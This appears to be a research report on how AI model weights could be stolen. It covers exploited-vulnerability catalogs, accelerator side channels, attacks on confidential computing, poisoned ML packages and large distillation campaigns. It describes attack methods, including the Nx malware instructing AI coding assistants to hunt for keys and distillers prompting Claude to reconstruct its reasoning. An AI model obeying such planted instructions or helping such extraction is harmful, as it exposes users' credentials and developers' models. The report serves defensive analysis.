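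The breakdown in the full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), suggests a narrower change than a general speeding up. The median dropped because fewer flaws took more than a year to be exploited, about 30 percent compared with 36 percent. In both periods, attackers had exploited just under 40 percent of the flaws before publication or within a month after it, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29 percent to 23 percent. Since the number of new flaws has grown so quickly, a larger share of exploited flaws would be recent even if attackers worked at the same pace as before.

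VPNCentral's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* cites another widely quoted and much more alarming figure, from Google's M-Trends 2026 report. The mean time to exploitation there is minus seven days, meaning that attacks typically start before a patch exists. VulnCheck's figure is a median, and the two companies see different attacks, so neither figure refutes the other. Neither is a safe guide to how long a particular company has.

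*Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that the date on which CISA lists a flaw doesn't identify when exploitation began. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) says the company's own evidence often predates CISA's by days, months or even years. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against vulnerable machines that VulnCheck had set up to observe attacks, and only 12 of those flaws had reached CISA's list. VulnCheck sells this kind of information, so it has a reason to advertise the gaps in a free list, and some of the other 49 may have been outside CISA's scope. But an attack on a machine that VulnCheck was watching is strong evidence that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

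### Coverage and efficiency

Two measures describe how well a list identifies exploited flaws. Coverage (recall, in statistics) is the share of exploited flaws that the list contains. Efficiency (precision) is the share of listed flaws that attackers exploit.

Suppose there are 1,000 known flaws and attackers exploit 50 of them. An editor could choose among three admission rules, each looser than the last:

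| What the rule admits | Flaws listed | Of these, exploited | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported attacks only | 20 | 20 | 40% | 100% |
| Also flaws with a public demonstration | 80 | 35 | 70% | 44% |
| Every known flaw | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5% |

Loosening the rule raises coverage and lowers efficiency. Admitting demonstrated flaws adds 60 entries, and attackers exploit 15 of them, or one in four. Admitting the rest adds 920 entries, of which attackers exploit another 15, or about one in 60. An organization that can fix 80 flaws would benefit only from the first addition.

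A better selection rule can also improve efficiency without reducing coverage. Many organizations fix every flaw with a severity score of 7 or higher out of 10, but severity measures how bad an attack would be and does little to predict whether anyone will attempt it. Empirical Security found that this rule selected just over half of all scored flaws and covered about 75 percent of the flaws exploited in the following 30 days, with an efficiency of about 6 percent. Choosing flaws by EPSS score gave roughly the same coverage while selecting only 6 percent of flaws, and efficiency rose to 47 percent. For a threat catalog, this means that some kinds of hypothesized entries are much more likely than others to be confirmed, but identifying them requires data on past outcomes.

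Both measures depend on what counts as success. If a flaw counts when it has been exploited at any time, the efficiency of CISA's list should be close to 100 percent. The list would be less efficient for predicting what attackers will use next month, because flaws usually stay on it permanently and attackers may have abandoned some of them years ago. Coverage is harder to measure, because nobody can count the exploited flaws that no sensor or investigator has noticed.

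EPSS looks much weaker when judged against CISA's list. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that fewer than 20 percent of the listed flaws had scored above 0.5 before CISA added them, and 22 percent had no score before their exploitation was known. The missing scores are a serious limit, since EPSS can't score a flaw until it has a CVE number. The low scores are a less serious problem. If attackers will exploit 1,000 out of 50,000 flaws that look alike, the correct score for each is 0.02, and all 1,000 will look like misses.

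CISA no longer treats inclusion on its list as the only reason to patch quickly. In June 2026, it issued a directive that ranks flaws by four factors: whether the flaw is on the list, whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives them (CISA, 2026). According to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*, agencies may have to fix a flaw in an exposed system within three days even if it isn't on the list, provided attackers can automate the attack and gain total control. CISA kept the list's strict evidence rule and used the directive to account for likely attacks.

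### Estimating what a list has missed

Mell and Spring propose a way to estimate how many exploited flaws a list lacks. Their measure, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), uses old EPSS scores to estimate the probability that somebody has already observed exploitation of a flaw. It divides the time since the flaw's first EPSS score into 30-day windows and takes the score at the start of each one. In simple form:

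LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the EPSS score in the first window, p₂ the score in the second, and so on. Each bracket is the chance that no exploitation of the flaw was observed in that window. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that none was observed in any window, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that exploitation was observed in at least one. If the last window is shorter than 30 days, Mell and Spring reduce its score in proportion.

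For example, a flaw that scores 0.02 in each of 12 monthly windows has a LEV of 1 − 0.98¹², or about 0.22, because the small chances add up over the year. Mell and Spring give a real case, a flaw in a WordPress support plugin. Its EPSS score never rose above 0.16 in the 20 windows after its publication in May 2023, yet its LEV reached 0.70.

Adding up the LEV values of many flaws gives the expected number that attackers have exploited. A thousand flaws with a LEV of 0.22 each should include about 220 exploited ones. Comparing this total with the number of flaws on a list shows roughly how many the list is missing, as long as both cover the same products.

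Mell and Spring ran the calculation for January 16, 2025:

| Flaws published since | Number of flaws | Expected to have been exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 66,125 | 1,006 | 1.5% |
| February 2022 | 94,440 | 4,410 | 4.7% |
| April 2021 | 112,754 | 9,791 | 8.7% |
| Any date | 273,979 | 39,925 | 14.6% |

The share grows partly because older flaws have had more time to attract attackers. The rows with larger shares also use worse data, because earlier versions of EPSS were less accurate and the oldest flaws had no scores for much of their history. The top row uses the best data but covers less than two years.

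CISA's list had 1,228 entries in December 2024, about 3 percent of the 39,925 flaws in the last row. This percentage doesn't measure the list's coverage, because many of those flaws would be in products outside its scope, and Mell and Spring give no total for the products within it. They found several hundred flaws with a LEV close to 1, many of which were missing from the lists of exploited vulnerabilities they checked.

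LEV is much better for estimating how many flaws are missing than for identifying them. Mell and Spring listed every flaw with a LEV above 0.1, and their list included less than 60 percent of the flaws on CISA's list. So many flaws have low values that attackers exploit a good number of them, and LEV doesn't identify which ones. Mell and Spring therefore say that it can't replace a list of observed exploitation.

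A flaw with a high LEV that isn't on CISA's list may be an omission, but Mell and Spring want reviewers to rule out other explanations first. The flaw may be outside the list's scope. The equation may rest on a bad assumption, or EPSS scores may be generally too high. The sensors may have recorded repeated attempts against systems that are all patched. Or attackers may not have exploited the flaw, even though it was a likely target. CISA should add the flaw only if someone then finds evidence of exploitation.

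### Why the estimate may be too high

Mell and Spring present LEV as a lower bound, but their argument doesn't establish this. They say EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used, because those attackers are likely to use them again and EPSS ignores past exploitation. The LEV formula, however, requires the chance of exploitation in each window for a flaw that nobody has exploited so far, so scores that are too low for already exploited flaws don't make LEV an underestimate.

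Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to LEV* disputes the argument too. It points out that leaving past exploitation out of a model is different from assuming that there was none. It also objects that the formula treats the windows as independent, while real attacks follow patterns. For example, if attackers exploit the same two of 100 similar-looking flaws every month and never touch the others, a forecaster who can't tell the flaws apart would correctly score each one at 0.02. After 12 months, the formula would imply about 22 exploited flaws, when the true number is two. The formula would be right only if attackers picked their two flaws independently each month.

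Real attackers do some of both. Risk Based Prioritization cites an analysis by Jay Jacobs, one of the creators of EPSS, which found that older exploited flaws account for most of the activity. This suggests that NIST's totals could be well above the number of flaws that sensors have detected in use. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) makes a similar assumption to extend a 30-day score to a year, and calls it naive.

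A second dispute is over Mell and Spring's suggestion to rank each flaw by the highest of its EPSS score, its LEV and, if it is on an exploited list, a value of 1. Risk Based Prioritization calls this a confusion of past and future, because a flaw that attackers used in 2022 may not interest them now. The suggestion makes sense for an organization that wants to fix everything attackers have ever used, which is the goal Mell and Spring state, but it would mislead one that wants to know which flaws attackers will use next month.

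Measuring LEV's accuracy requires data on when attackers first exploited each flaw. Mell and Spring say that no suitable public dataset exists, that the margin of error is unknown, and that NIST was looking for companies willing to share their records. Until someone tests LEV against such data, it is useful for finding candidates to investigate, but its totals are too uncertain to judge how complete a list is.

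### From flaws to techniques and vectors

Coverage and efficiency apply to any threat catalog, but most of the numbers don't. ATT&CK has 706 entries for enterprise networks and RAND's first list has 38, so a security team can at least read them all. A loose rule without a ranking is useless with nearly 400,000 flaws. A few doubtful entries in a list of 38 vectors do little harm until someone pays to defend against them, at which point one unnecessary shielded building could cost more than thousands of unnecessary software updates.

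Techniques and vectors are also much broader than flaws. A CVE entry describes one defect in one product, and most such defects never interest an attacker, whereas a vector such as compromised credentials is so broad that somebody is bound to have used it. This is why roughly 32 of RAND's 38 vectors have been used in a real case, compared with a few percent of known flaws. The high share mostly reflects how broadly the vectors are worded, and it doesn't show that RAND's experts forecast better than EPSS.

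*Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (Mell, Bojanova and Cardoso Galhardo, 2024) estimates the chance of exploitation in a 30-day window for 130 weaknesses, which are types of programming or design error and so broader than single flaws. It found that attackers weren't constantly exploiting 92 percent of them. The estimates were possible because each weakness groups many CVE entries that already have scores. No similar set of scored entries exists for bribery, planted employees or stolen backups.

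The biggest obstacle is the scarcity of outcomes. EPSS's developers see attackers exploit thousands of flaws each month, so they soon find out if their scores are wrong. Suppose an expert gives each of 20 ways to steal model weights a 5 percent chance of use in the coming year. If the chances are independent and the expert is exactly right, there is still about a 36 percent chance that none will be used, so a year without any would be very weak evidence about the expert's judgment. RAND's feasibility scores also can't be used in a formula like LEV, because they don't give the chance that anyone will try in a given period.

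Technique catalogs, like lists of exploited vulnerabilities, can be accurate and still leave out a great deal. CISA's list is probably right about nearly all of its entries, yet VulnCheck's is more than twice as long. An editor could look for omissions in a technique catalog by checking it against independent collections of incident reports, but would have to allow for attacks that the catalog covers under broader entries, as ATT&CK does with SQL injection.

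Such a comparison would still find only attacks that somebody detected. EPSS predicts observed exploitation, and LEV inherits this limit. A flaw that an intelligence service uses against a few chosen targets could therefore have low EPSS and LEV scores and be missing from every list of exploited vulnerabilities while the operation stays secret.

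## Accelerator side channels in research and in practice

RAND's experts disagreed about side channels more than about almost any other way to steal model weights. In a side-channel attack, a thief infers data from what a chip gives off as it works, such as heat or radio waves. For AI models, those chips are accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the models' arithmetic. Researchers have tested accelerators often enough to show where these attacks are and aren't plausible.

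### How a chip can leak data

RAND's Sella Nevo gives an example in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. RSA, a widely used encryption method, multiplies some numbers and squares others, and the two operations use different amounts of electricity. Someone who tracks a machine's power use can tell which operation it is doing and work out the secret key within minutes.

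AI models can leak in a similar way. To answer a prompt, a chip multiplies the model's weights by numbers derived from the prompt, and its power use depends slightly on those values. Researchers who know the inputs can try different guesses for a weight, predict how power use would vary across inputs for each guess, and see which best fits the measurements. The same currents give off radio waves, so an antenna can sometimes replace a direct measurement. Timing tends to reveal coarser facts. *Guess My Weight* (2026) cites earlier work that used timing to identify the type of formula a network applies between its layers, and used power and emissions to recover inputs and identify kinds of layers.

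A chip can also leave data in its memory when one program finishes and another begins. In January 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let them read a language model's responses from data left in GPU memory. The attacker needs a program running on the same machine. RAND notes that the leftover data might include weights, but lists the flaw with other defects in machine learning software and hardware, not with side channels.

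A thief could try to read the weights themselves through a side channel. According to RAND, many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, because the weights are so large and side channels carry so little information. A thief could avoid that problem by reading something much smaller, such as the key that decrypts a stored copy.

### Reading weights with a probe or an antenna

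The best evidence that weights can leak through emissions comes from small computers. In 2025, Peter Horvath and colleagues published BarraCUDA, an attack on the Jetson Nano, an NVIDIA board for devices such as robots and cameras. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attackers had physical access to the board, knew the network's structure and chose its inputs. They took about 15 million measurements over 10 days.

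In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) got better results from a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano. With a probe at the exposed chip, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They needed at most a few hundred thousand measurements on average, and in one example the correct value ranked first after about 10,000. They also attacked the chip's Tensor Cores, the circuits that perform most of the computation in large models, which earlier attacks of this kind had not targeted.

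However, they chose the inputs so that each result depended on only one weight. That doesn't work on a language model, which first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers that the attacker can't set freely.

In their other experiment, they tried to identify three of the more than one billion weights in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. They ran the model on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, and an antenna a meter away, behind glass, picked up signals that depended on the weights. For each of the three weights, they assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before it, which left 5,106 possible values. After two million measurements, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

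Without that head start, recovering one weight could require testing up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations, and the attacker would have to repeat this for every other weight. Horvath and colleagues say that extracting a full model remains challenging and that the long-distance attack isn't yet practical. They add that metal shielding would stop the long-distance leak.

They think a more realistic victim is a company that adapts a public model by changing only a small set of its weights. A thief who already has the public model would need to steal only those changes, but would have to steal all the weights of a leading model whose developer has never released any of it.

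A guarded data center would be even harder to attack. A leading model runs on many chips at once, so a single probe would capture only part of the model. The chips also sit under cooling equipment, and Horvath and colleagues warn that removing the heat sink from even a consumer card can damage it or make it shut down, which would give the attack away.

### Spying from another program on the same machine

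Some attacks need no physical access. Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one server, and Nevo calls side channels "a huge problem" there because customers can sometimes infer what others on the same server are doing.

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, tested this on NVIDIA's GH200, a data center product that joins a processor and a GPU. Operators can divide the GPU into partitions meant to keep customers apart. The researchers found that all the partitions share the system that moves data between the processor's memory and the GPU's, and that one customer's activity delays another's.

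A user without administrator rights could use these delays to identify, with roughly 90 percent accuracy, which language model a neighbor was running. The user could also estimate the length of the neighbor's prompt, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The attack recovered no weights, but knowing which model is running could help someone extract them by another method.

NVIDIA told the researchers it doesn't consider this a security issue. It said the leak is coarse and that customers who don't trust each other don't share the chip's high-speed connection. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require customers to share it.

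They also used the leak to send data secretly from one partition to another at about 8,500 bits per second. This requires a cooperating program on the victim's side, so the figure applies only to a thief who has already planted one. At that speed, stealing one terabyte would take about 30 years, while stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds.

The test hardware was much closer to a real data center than a Jetson board is, and some experiments ran on a commercial cloud. But the weights of a leading model wouldn't fit in one partition of a chip, and a developer can avoid the problem by not sharing its machines with untrusted users.

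Other software attacks change memory instead of observing it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighboring cells. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* quotes researchers who used this method on a GPU and reported "leakage of sensitive LLM weights". University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* explains that the attack also exploits a flaw in the GPU's drivers, which can give the attacker administrator access to the whole machine.

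*New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, August 2026) reported a related attack that got past error-correcting memory, a common defense against flipped bits, and took full control of the host computer.

Rowhammer, which isn't strictly a side channel, may be a more direct threat to weights, because someone who controls the machine may be able to copy the weights at full speed. But the RTX A6000 is a workstation card and uses a different type of memory from data center chips such as NVIDIA's H100, so the result may not carry over to them.

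### Attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect data even from whoever runs the server. It encrypts a program's memory with keys that the server's operating system never has. The server also has to pass attestation, in which the hardware signs a report on what the server is running so that a remote customer can check it before sending anything secret.

NVIDIA's protection has improved with each generation of chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or its links to other GPUs. The newer B100 encrypts those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the current design as protecting weights the whole time they are in use.

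In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked attestation by placing a device on the connection between processor and memory in recent Intel and AMD servers. The memory encryption in these servers always turns the same data at the same location into the same scrambled text, so the team could find patterns in the traffic and work out secret keys. The device cost less than $1,000 in secondhand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

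Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports with a key taken from an Intel processor. They then ran GPU jobs without protection and still passed NVIDIA's check, partly by presenting a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. The applications they broke this way included a front end for a language model.

This matters for weights even though the researchers didn't extract any. An AI company might send encrypted weights to another firm's data center and release the decryption key only to a server that passes attestation. An operator who could forge the attestation report would receive the key and could copy the whole model. The size of the weights, which makes them so hard to read from emissions, wouldn't prevent this.

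In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) disclosed a device made from $159 worth of parts that someone can install in minutes. The device drops some writes to memory, so the server keeps using old data as if it were new. On Intel servers, the researchers used it to expose a protected program's memory and to forge attestation. DDRop isn't a side channel in the narrow sense, because it tampers with memory rather than eavesdropping on it. The attacker needs brief physical access once, and control of the server's software.

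The manufacturers don't dispute that such attacks work. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail because its design doesn't cover physical attacks, and Intel (2025) also treats them as out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that an update can't fix the encryption in Intel's current processors.

How realistic these tests are for a guarded data center depends on who employs the guards. If an AI company runs its own building, an outsider has to get past security, recruit a technician or tamper with parts before delivery. If the company rents space, the guards work for the operator, and confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust that operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention governments that compel an operator to grant access, which physical security does not prevent.

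| Demonstration | Hardware | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kraken*, with a probe | Jetson Orin Nano | Exposed chip, chosen inputs | All 288 first-layer weights of a small network |
| *Kraken*, with an antenna | RTX 4090 | Within a meter, seven neighboring weights known | One weight ranked first out of three |
| *PAGE404* | GH200 | Ordinary account on a shared GPU | Which model was running, prompt length |
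| *TEE.fail* | Intel and AMD servers | Device in the server, control of the operating system | Attestation keys |
| *DDRop* | Intel and AMD servers | Brief visit to the server, control of its software | Protected memory and forged attestation on Intel |

### What is known about real use

Researchers demonstrated all of these attacks on AI hardware, and none of the works describing them reports a theft from a real victim. The examples of attacks on GPUs and AI models in RAND's side-channel entry also come from research, and its real cases involve older targets.

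In one of them, the CIA studied the emanations of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up through microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. RAND also quotes a 1988 US Navy manual that says foreign governments continually attacked secure American facilities to exploit such emanations. These cases are good evidence that intelligence services will go to great trouble to use a side channel. But a cipher machine's secrets are tiny compared with a model's weights, so the cases are much better analogous evidence for the theft of keys than for the theft of weights.

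The closest precedent in modern chips is a pair of processor flaws called Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed on January 3, 2018. To save time, processors carry out some instructions before they know whether the program will need them. They discard the unneeded results but leave traces in the cache, which a program can detect by timing its own memory accesses. This lets the program read data it has no permission to see. The flaws affected most computers then in use, and manufacturers and software companies rushed to release fixes.

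Exploit code for both flaws has been public for years, but most of the well-documented examples since 2018 are research and testing tools. The fixes may have made the flaws unattractive, or attackers may have had easier options, such as stolen passwords. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, because reading memory this way leaves little trace in ordinary logs. A shortage of reports is therefore weaker evidence against a side channel than against ransomware, whose victims find out they were attacked.

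### The case for worrying and the case against

The best argument against worrying about side channels is that a thief would nearly always have an easier way to steal the weights. Reading weights from emissions requires equipment close to the chips, detailed knowledge of how they run the model, and an enormous number of clean measurements. Someone who can get that close might do better to bribe an employee or copy a badly protected backup. Laboratory progress has also been narrow. Attacks have moved from a small board to a newer small board, and then to recovering a single weight in a small language model from one meter away. RAND's remark about the size of the weights also still holds.

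The best counterargument is that a thief doesn't need to read the weights, because a key is enough, and researchers have repeatedly extracted keys. RAND cites a case in which researchers extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment costing $3,000. *TEE.fail* extracted attestation keys from current servers. Equipment prices have fallen so quickly that they no longer rule out any attacker. Published research is also a poor guide to what states can do. According to RAND, the US government had known about compromising emanations since World War II, but the first unclassified paper on them appeared in 1985.

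The two arguments are largely about different attacks, so they can both be right. RAND's scoring may have led experts to rate different attacks, because it counts stealing a key as a success even if more steps remain. An expert thinking of a key could reasonably give a high score, while one thinking of terabytes leaking through a power cable would give a low one. Readers can't tell from the published scores which attack was being rated. This can't explain all of the disagreement, since experts who agree on the attack may still disagree about how often a state would get a device into the right server.

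The published evidence strongly supports protecting keys and attestation, at least for companies that run their models in other people's data centers. There is little support for treating emissions as a way to copy a leading model, and Horvath and colleagues, who have done some of the most advanced work on it, don't claim otherwise.

### Which catalogs would list the route

The answer depends on how narrowly an editor words the entry, so the table applies each catalog's rule to three versions of it. EMB3D covers embedded devices, so for servers the table shows the label EMB3D's definitions would give if they applied.

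| Version of the attack | ATT&CK | RAND | ATLAS | EMB3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover a small network's weights from a device in the attacker's hands | Not listed | Covered by the side-channel vector | Feasible or Demonstrated | Proof of Concept |
| Steal a server's attestation keys and run a model without protection | Not listed | Covered by the side-channel vector | Demonstrated | Proof of Concept |
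| Copy all the weights of a leading model from a guarded data center through emissions | Not listed | Covered by the same vector | No matching label | Theoretic |

ATT&CK's current rule excludes all three as laboratory work. Under the older design paper, the editors could list the theft of attestation keys as an unreported technique if they thought attackers were likely to adopt it. The Egyptian cipher machine case wouldn't help justify a listing, because the spies listened from the office below instead of breaking into a computer network.

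An attack's ATLAS label depends on what counts as a realistic system. A two-layer network on a commercial board might or might not qualify. *TEE.fail* more clearly qualifies because it broke working applications on current servers. Nobody has copied a leading model through an accelerator's emissions, even in research, so that attack doesn't reach the lowest ATLAS label.

The first version fits EMB3D's conditions well, because anyone can buy a Jetson board and feed it inputs. An editor could still object that a two-layer network isn't a realistic target and call the attack theoretic. The third version fails the first condition, because nobody has shown that the attack has its intended effect.

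RAND's list is the only one of the four that covers all three versions, and it puts them in a single entry. That entry qualifies easily because spies have used side channels against other equipment. If RAND split the entry in two, key theft would still qualify on the same evidence. Reading out full weights would have no real-world case to support it, so it would qualify only if a majority of the experts called it likely, which is doubtful because many people consider it infeasible.

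## Supply-chain attacks and model distillation checked against incidents

In 2024, RAND listed five attack vectors specific to AI but acknowledged that real examples were scarce. If attackers have used those vectors since, that would support RAND's rule that an attack can be listed if experts vouch for it, even before anyone reports one. Two of the five now have enough public history to check: compromise of the machine learning supply chain (the packages, model files and tools that AI developers install) and distillation.

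Checking RAND's attack vectors against incidents requires knowing when RAND first listed each one. According to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*, an interim version of RAND's report came out in October 2023. RAND's newsletter *Policy Currents* (2024) announced the final report on May 30, 2024. VentureBeat wrote in October 2023 that the interim version contained 40 vectors and quoted its claim that "these attack vectors are actively executed". The final report has 38 and makes that claim only about the vast majority of them. VentureBeat doesn't name all 40, so RAND may have first listed a given AI vector on either date.

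### Poisoned packages and model files

AI developers build much of their software from packages that other people publish. A short command downloads a package from a public index such as PyPI, the main one for Python, and the package's code then runs with the developer's permissions. Model files saved in pickle, a common Python format, can also contain code that runs when someone loads them.

Researchers have warned about this kind of attack since at least 2011, when Marco Slaviero showed at the Black Hat security conference how to build attacks from pickle files. In 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg applied the idea to models themselves in their BadNets paper. They trained a model that read road signs correctly but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a small sticker on it.

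The demonstration closest to later attacks came in February 2021, when the security researcher Alex Birsan described "dependency confusion". He uploaded packages to public indexes under names that companies used for their own internal packages, and the companies' computers fetched his versions instead. His code ran inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft.

The same trick reached AI developers in the last week of 2022. PyTorch, one of the main tools for building AI models, offered a daily test version that needed a package called torchtriton. Someone uploaded a malicious package with that name to PyPI, and the installer downloaded it instead of the genuine one. PyTorch's maintainers reported that the malicious code collected SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It uploaded only files smaller than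 100 kilobytes, so it could take at most about 100 megabytes from that folder. That is too little to hold the weights of a leading model, which can be 10,000 times larger, but a stolen key might have given the attacker access to a server that held them.

RAND cites the PyTorch case as a real compromise, which is probably right but not certain. A message on the site that received the data said the sender was looking for vulnerable companies and would delete the data after reporting the problem. If that was true, the incident was closer to an unauthorized test than to a theft. But taking strangers' login keys goes well beyond what Birsan did, and PyTorch's maintainers treated the package as malicious.

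The other real attacks in RAND's entry exploited flaws in the Ray framework. Their motive was plainly criminal, because the intruders used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The security company Oligo disclosed the attacks in March 2024 and traced them back to September 2023. However, the intruders got in through exposed servers and didn't need to poison any software.

In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, that could run malicious code when loaded. One opened a connection that would let an outsider control the machine, but JFrog thought researchers rather than attackers might have made it.

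### Supply-chain incidents after the listing

Attackers have since poisoned several tools that AI developers use:

| Date | Software | What the malicious code did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ultralytics, a library for image-recognition models | Mined cryptocurrency |
| August 2025 | Nx, a general tool for building software | Stole access tokens and keys, partly by telling AI coding assistants on the machine to look for them |
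| March 2026 | LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many companies' models | Stole cloud credentials, keys and access tokens |

The LiteLLM attack came closest to the leading laboratories. Mercor, which supplies them with training data made by experts, confirmed that it was among the companies affected.

None of these disclosures reported stolen weights. The attackers wanted computing power or credentials, and they poisoned packages used by thousands of organizations, most of which have no valuable model to steal. Stolen credentials could still lead to weights if their owner had access to the storage where the weights are kept. The public reports of these incidents provide no evidence of how often this would work, which depends on how the company limits each account.

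Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes related thefts by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group. They stole AI API keys, which programs use to access a paid model, from victims' software suppliers, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Another suspected affiliate broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. These cases fit RAND's general supply-chain vectors better than its AI-specific one. They are good evidence that criminals attack suppliers to reach their customers, but the stolen keys did not give access to model weights.

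The LiteLLM attack matches the AI-specific vector as RAND wrote it, while the attack on Nx only resembles it, because Nx is an ordinary programming tool. But RAND's entry covers tampering with GPUs, training labels, software and the model itself. The poisoned packages confirm only the software part, so a company deciding whether to inspect its chips for tampering would learn almost nothing from them.

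The 2026 RAND list for research insights no longer has a separate entry for this vector. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss poisoned machine learning components together with other software supply-chain attacks. Their experts considered hardware tampering much harder than software attacks for amateurs and lone professionals, because it takes physical access, connections with manufacturers or a long-running operation. Separating software from hardware attacks makes the entry easier to check against incidents.

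### Distillation from 2023 to 2026

Outsiders can distill a model that they reach only through a paid service. Stanford researchers demonstrated this in March 2023 by building Alpaca for less than $600. They used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples, then trained one of Meta's published models on them.

RAND's 2024 appendix supports the distillation entry with a Microsoft testing tool and an academic study, but a partly admitted commercial case already existed. In December 2023, The Verge reported that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had secretly used OpenAI's service at almost every stage of developing its own language model. According to TechNode (2023), ByteDance acknowledged using GPT-generated data to annotate its model but said it had removed the data by mid-2023. OpenAI described the use as minimal and suspended the account while it investigated. Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims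 It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023) reported that ByteDance denied breaking OpenAI's terms and said it had introduced safeguards in April.

Suspicion then turned to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025. Few models at the time could work through a problem in steps before answering, and OpenAI's o1 was the best known. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek might have trained R1 on questions and answers from o1. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, so an imitator could have collected only its answers.

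A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) described a way around that obstacle. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending its Claude models more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced training examples in bulk. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could guide another model's training.

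Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories bought it from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The reported numbers grew quickly. The American radio station WDEZ reports that in September 2026 Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. These peaked at nearly 3 million a day from about 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

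The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US companies' models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies date the campaigns back to at least late 2024 and write that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. OpenAI then accused Moonshot on September 30, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

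### How good the evidence is

Anthropic can see who sends requests to Claude, but not what they do with the answers. It linked the accounts to laboratories through internet addresses, payment methods and other data about the requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't check most of this evidence.

The case is strongest against MiniMax, which accounted for about four-fifths of the February total. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the timing fit MiniMax's public plans. MiniMax also redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

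Anthropic reported only about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, less than 1 percent of the total. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by NSA, CISA and FBI that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development, unless DeepSeek took much more from other American models. The agencies' account of DeepSeek also gets dates wrong. It says that the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both were released after that period, and R1 had been available since January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list is still an unreliable record of when events happened.

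Anthropic has its own interests here, since it competes with these laboratories and supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, citing distillation in its report as a reason for them. But OpenAI and three government agencies made overlapping accusations, and some of Anthropic's industry partners saw the same behavior on their own platforms. There is strong evidence that Chinese laboratories collected answers on a large scale, but much weaker evidence on how much their models improved as a result, because nobody has published a comparison of these models trained with and without the answers.

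The accused companies have given outsiders little evidence against these claims. TechInformed wrote that none of the three laboratories named in February had replied publicly by the time it published. In September, China's commerce ministry called the US accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also called distillation a neutral and common practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Its reply is more a defense of distillation than a denial that it happened. The comparison with American companies is also incomplete, because developers that publish their weights for anyone to use usually permit much more than developers whose terms of service ban copying.

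### Why some wouldn't call distillation weight theft

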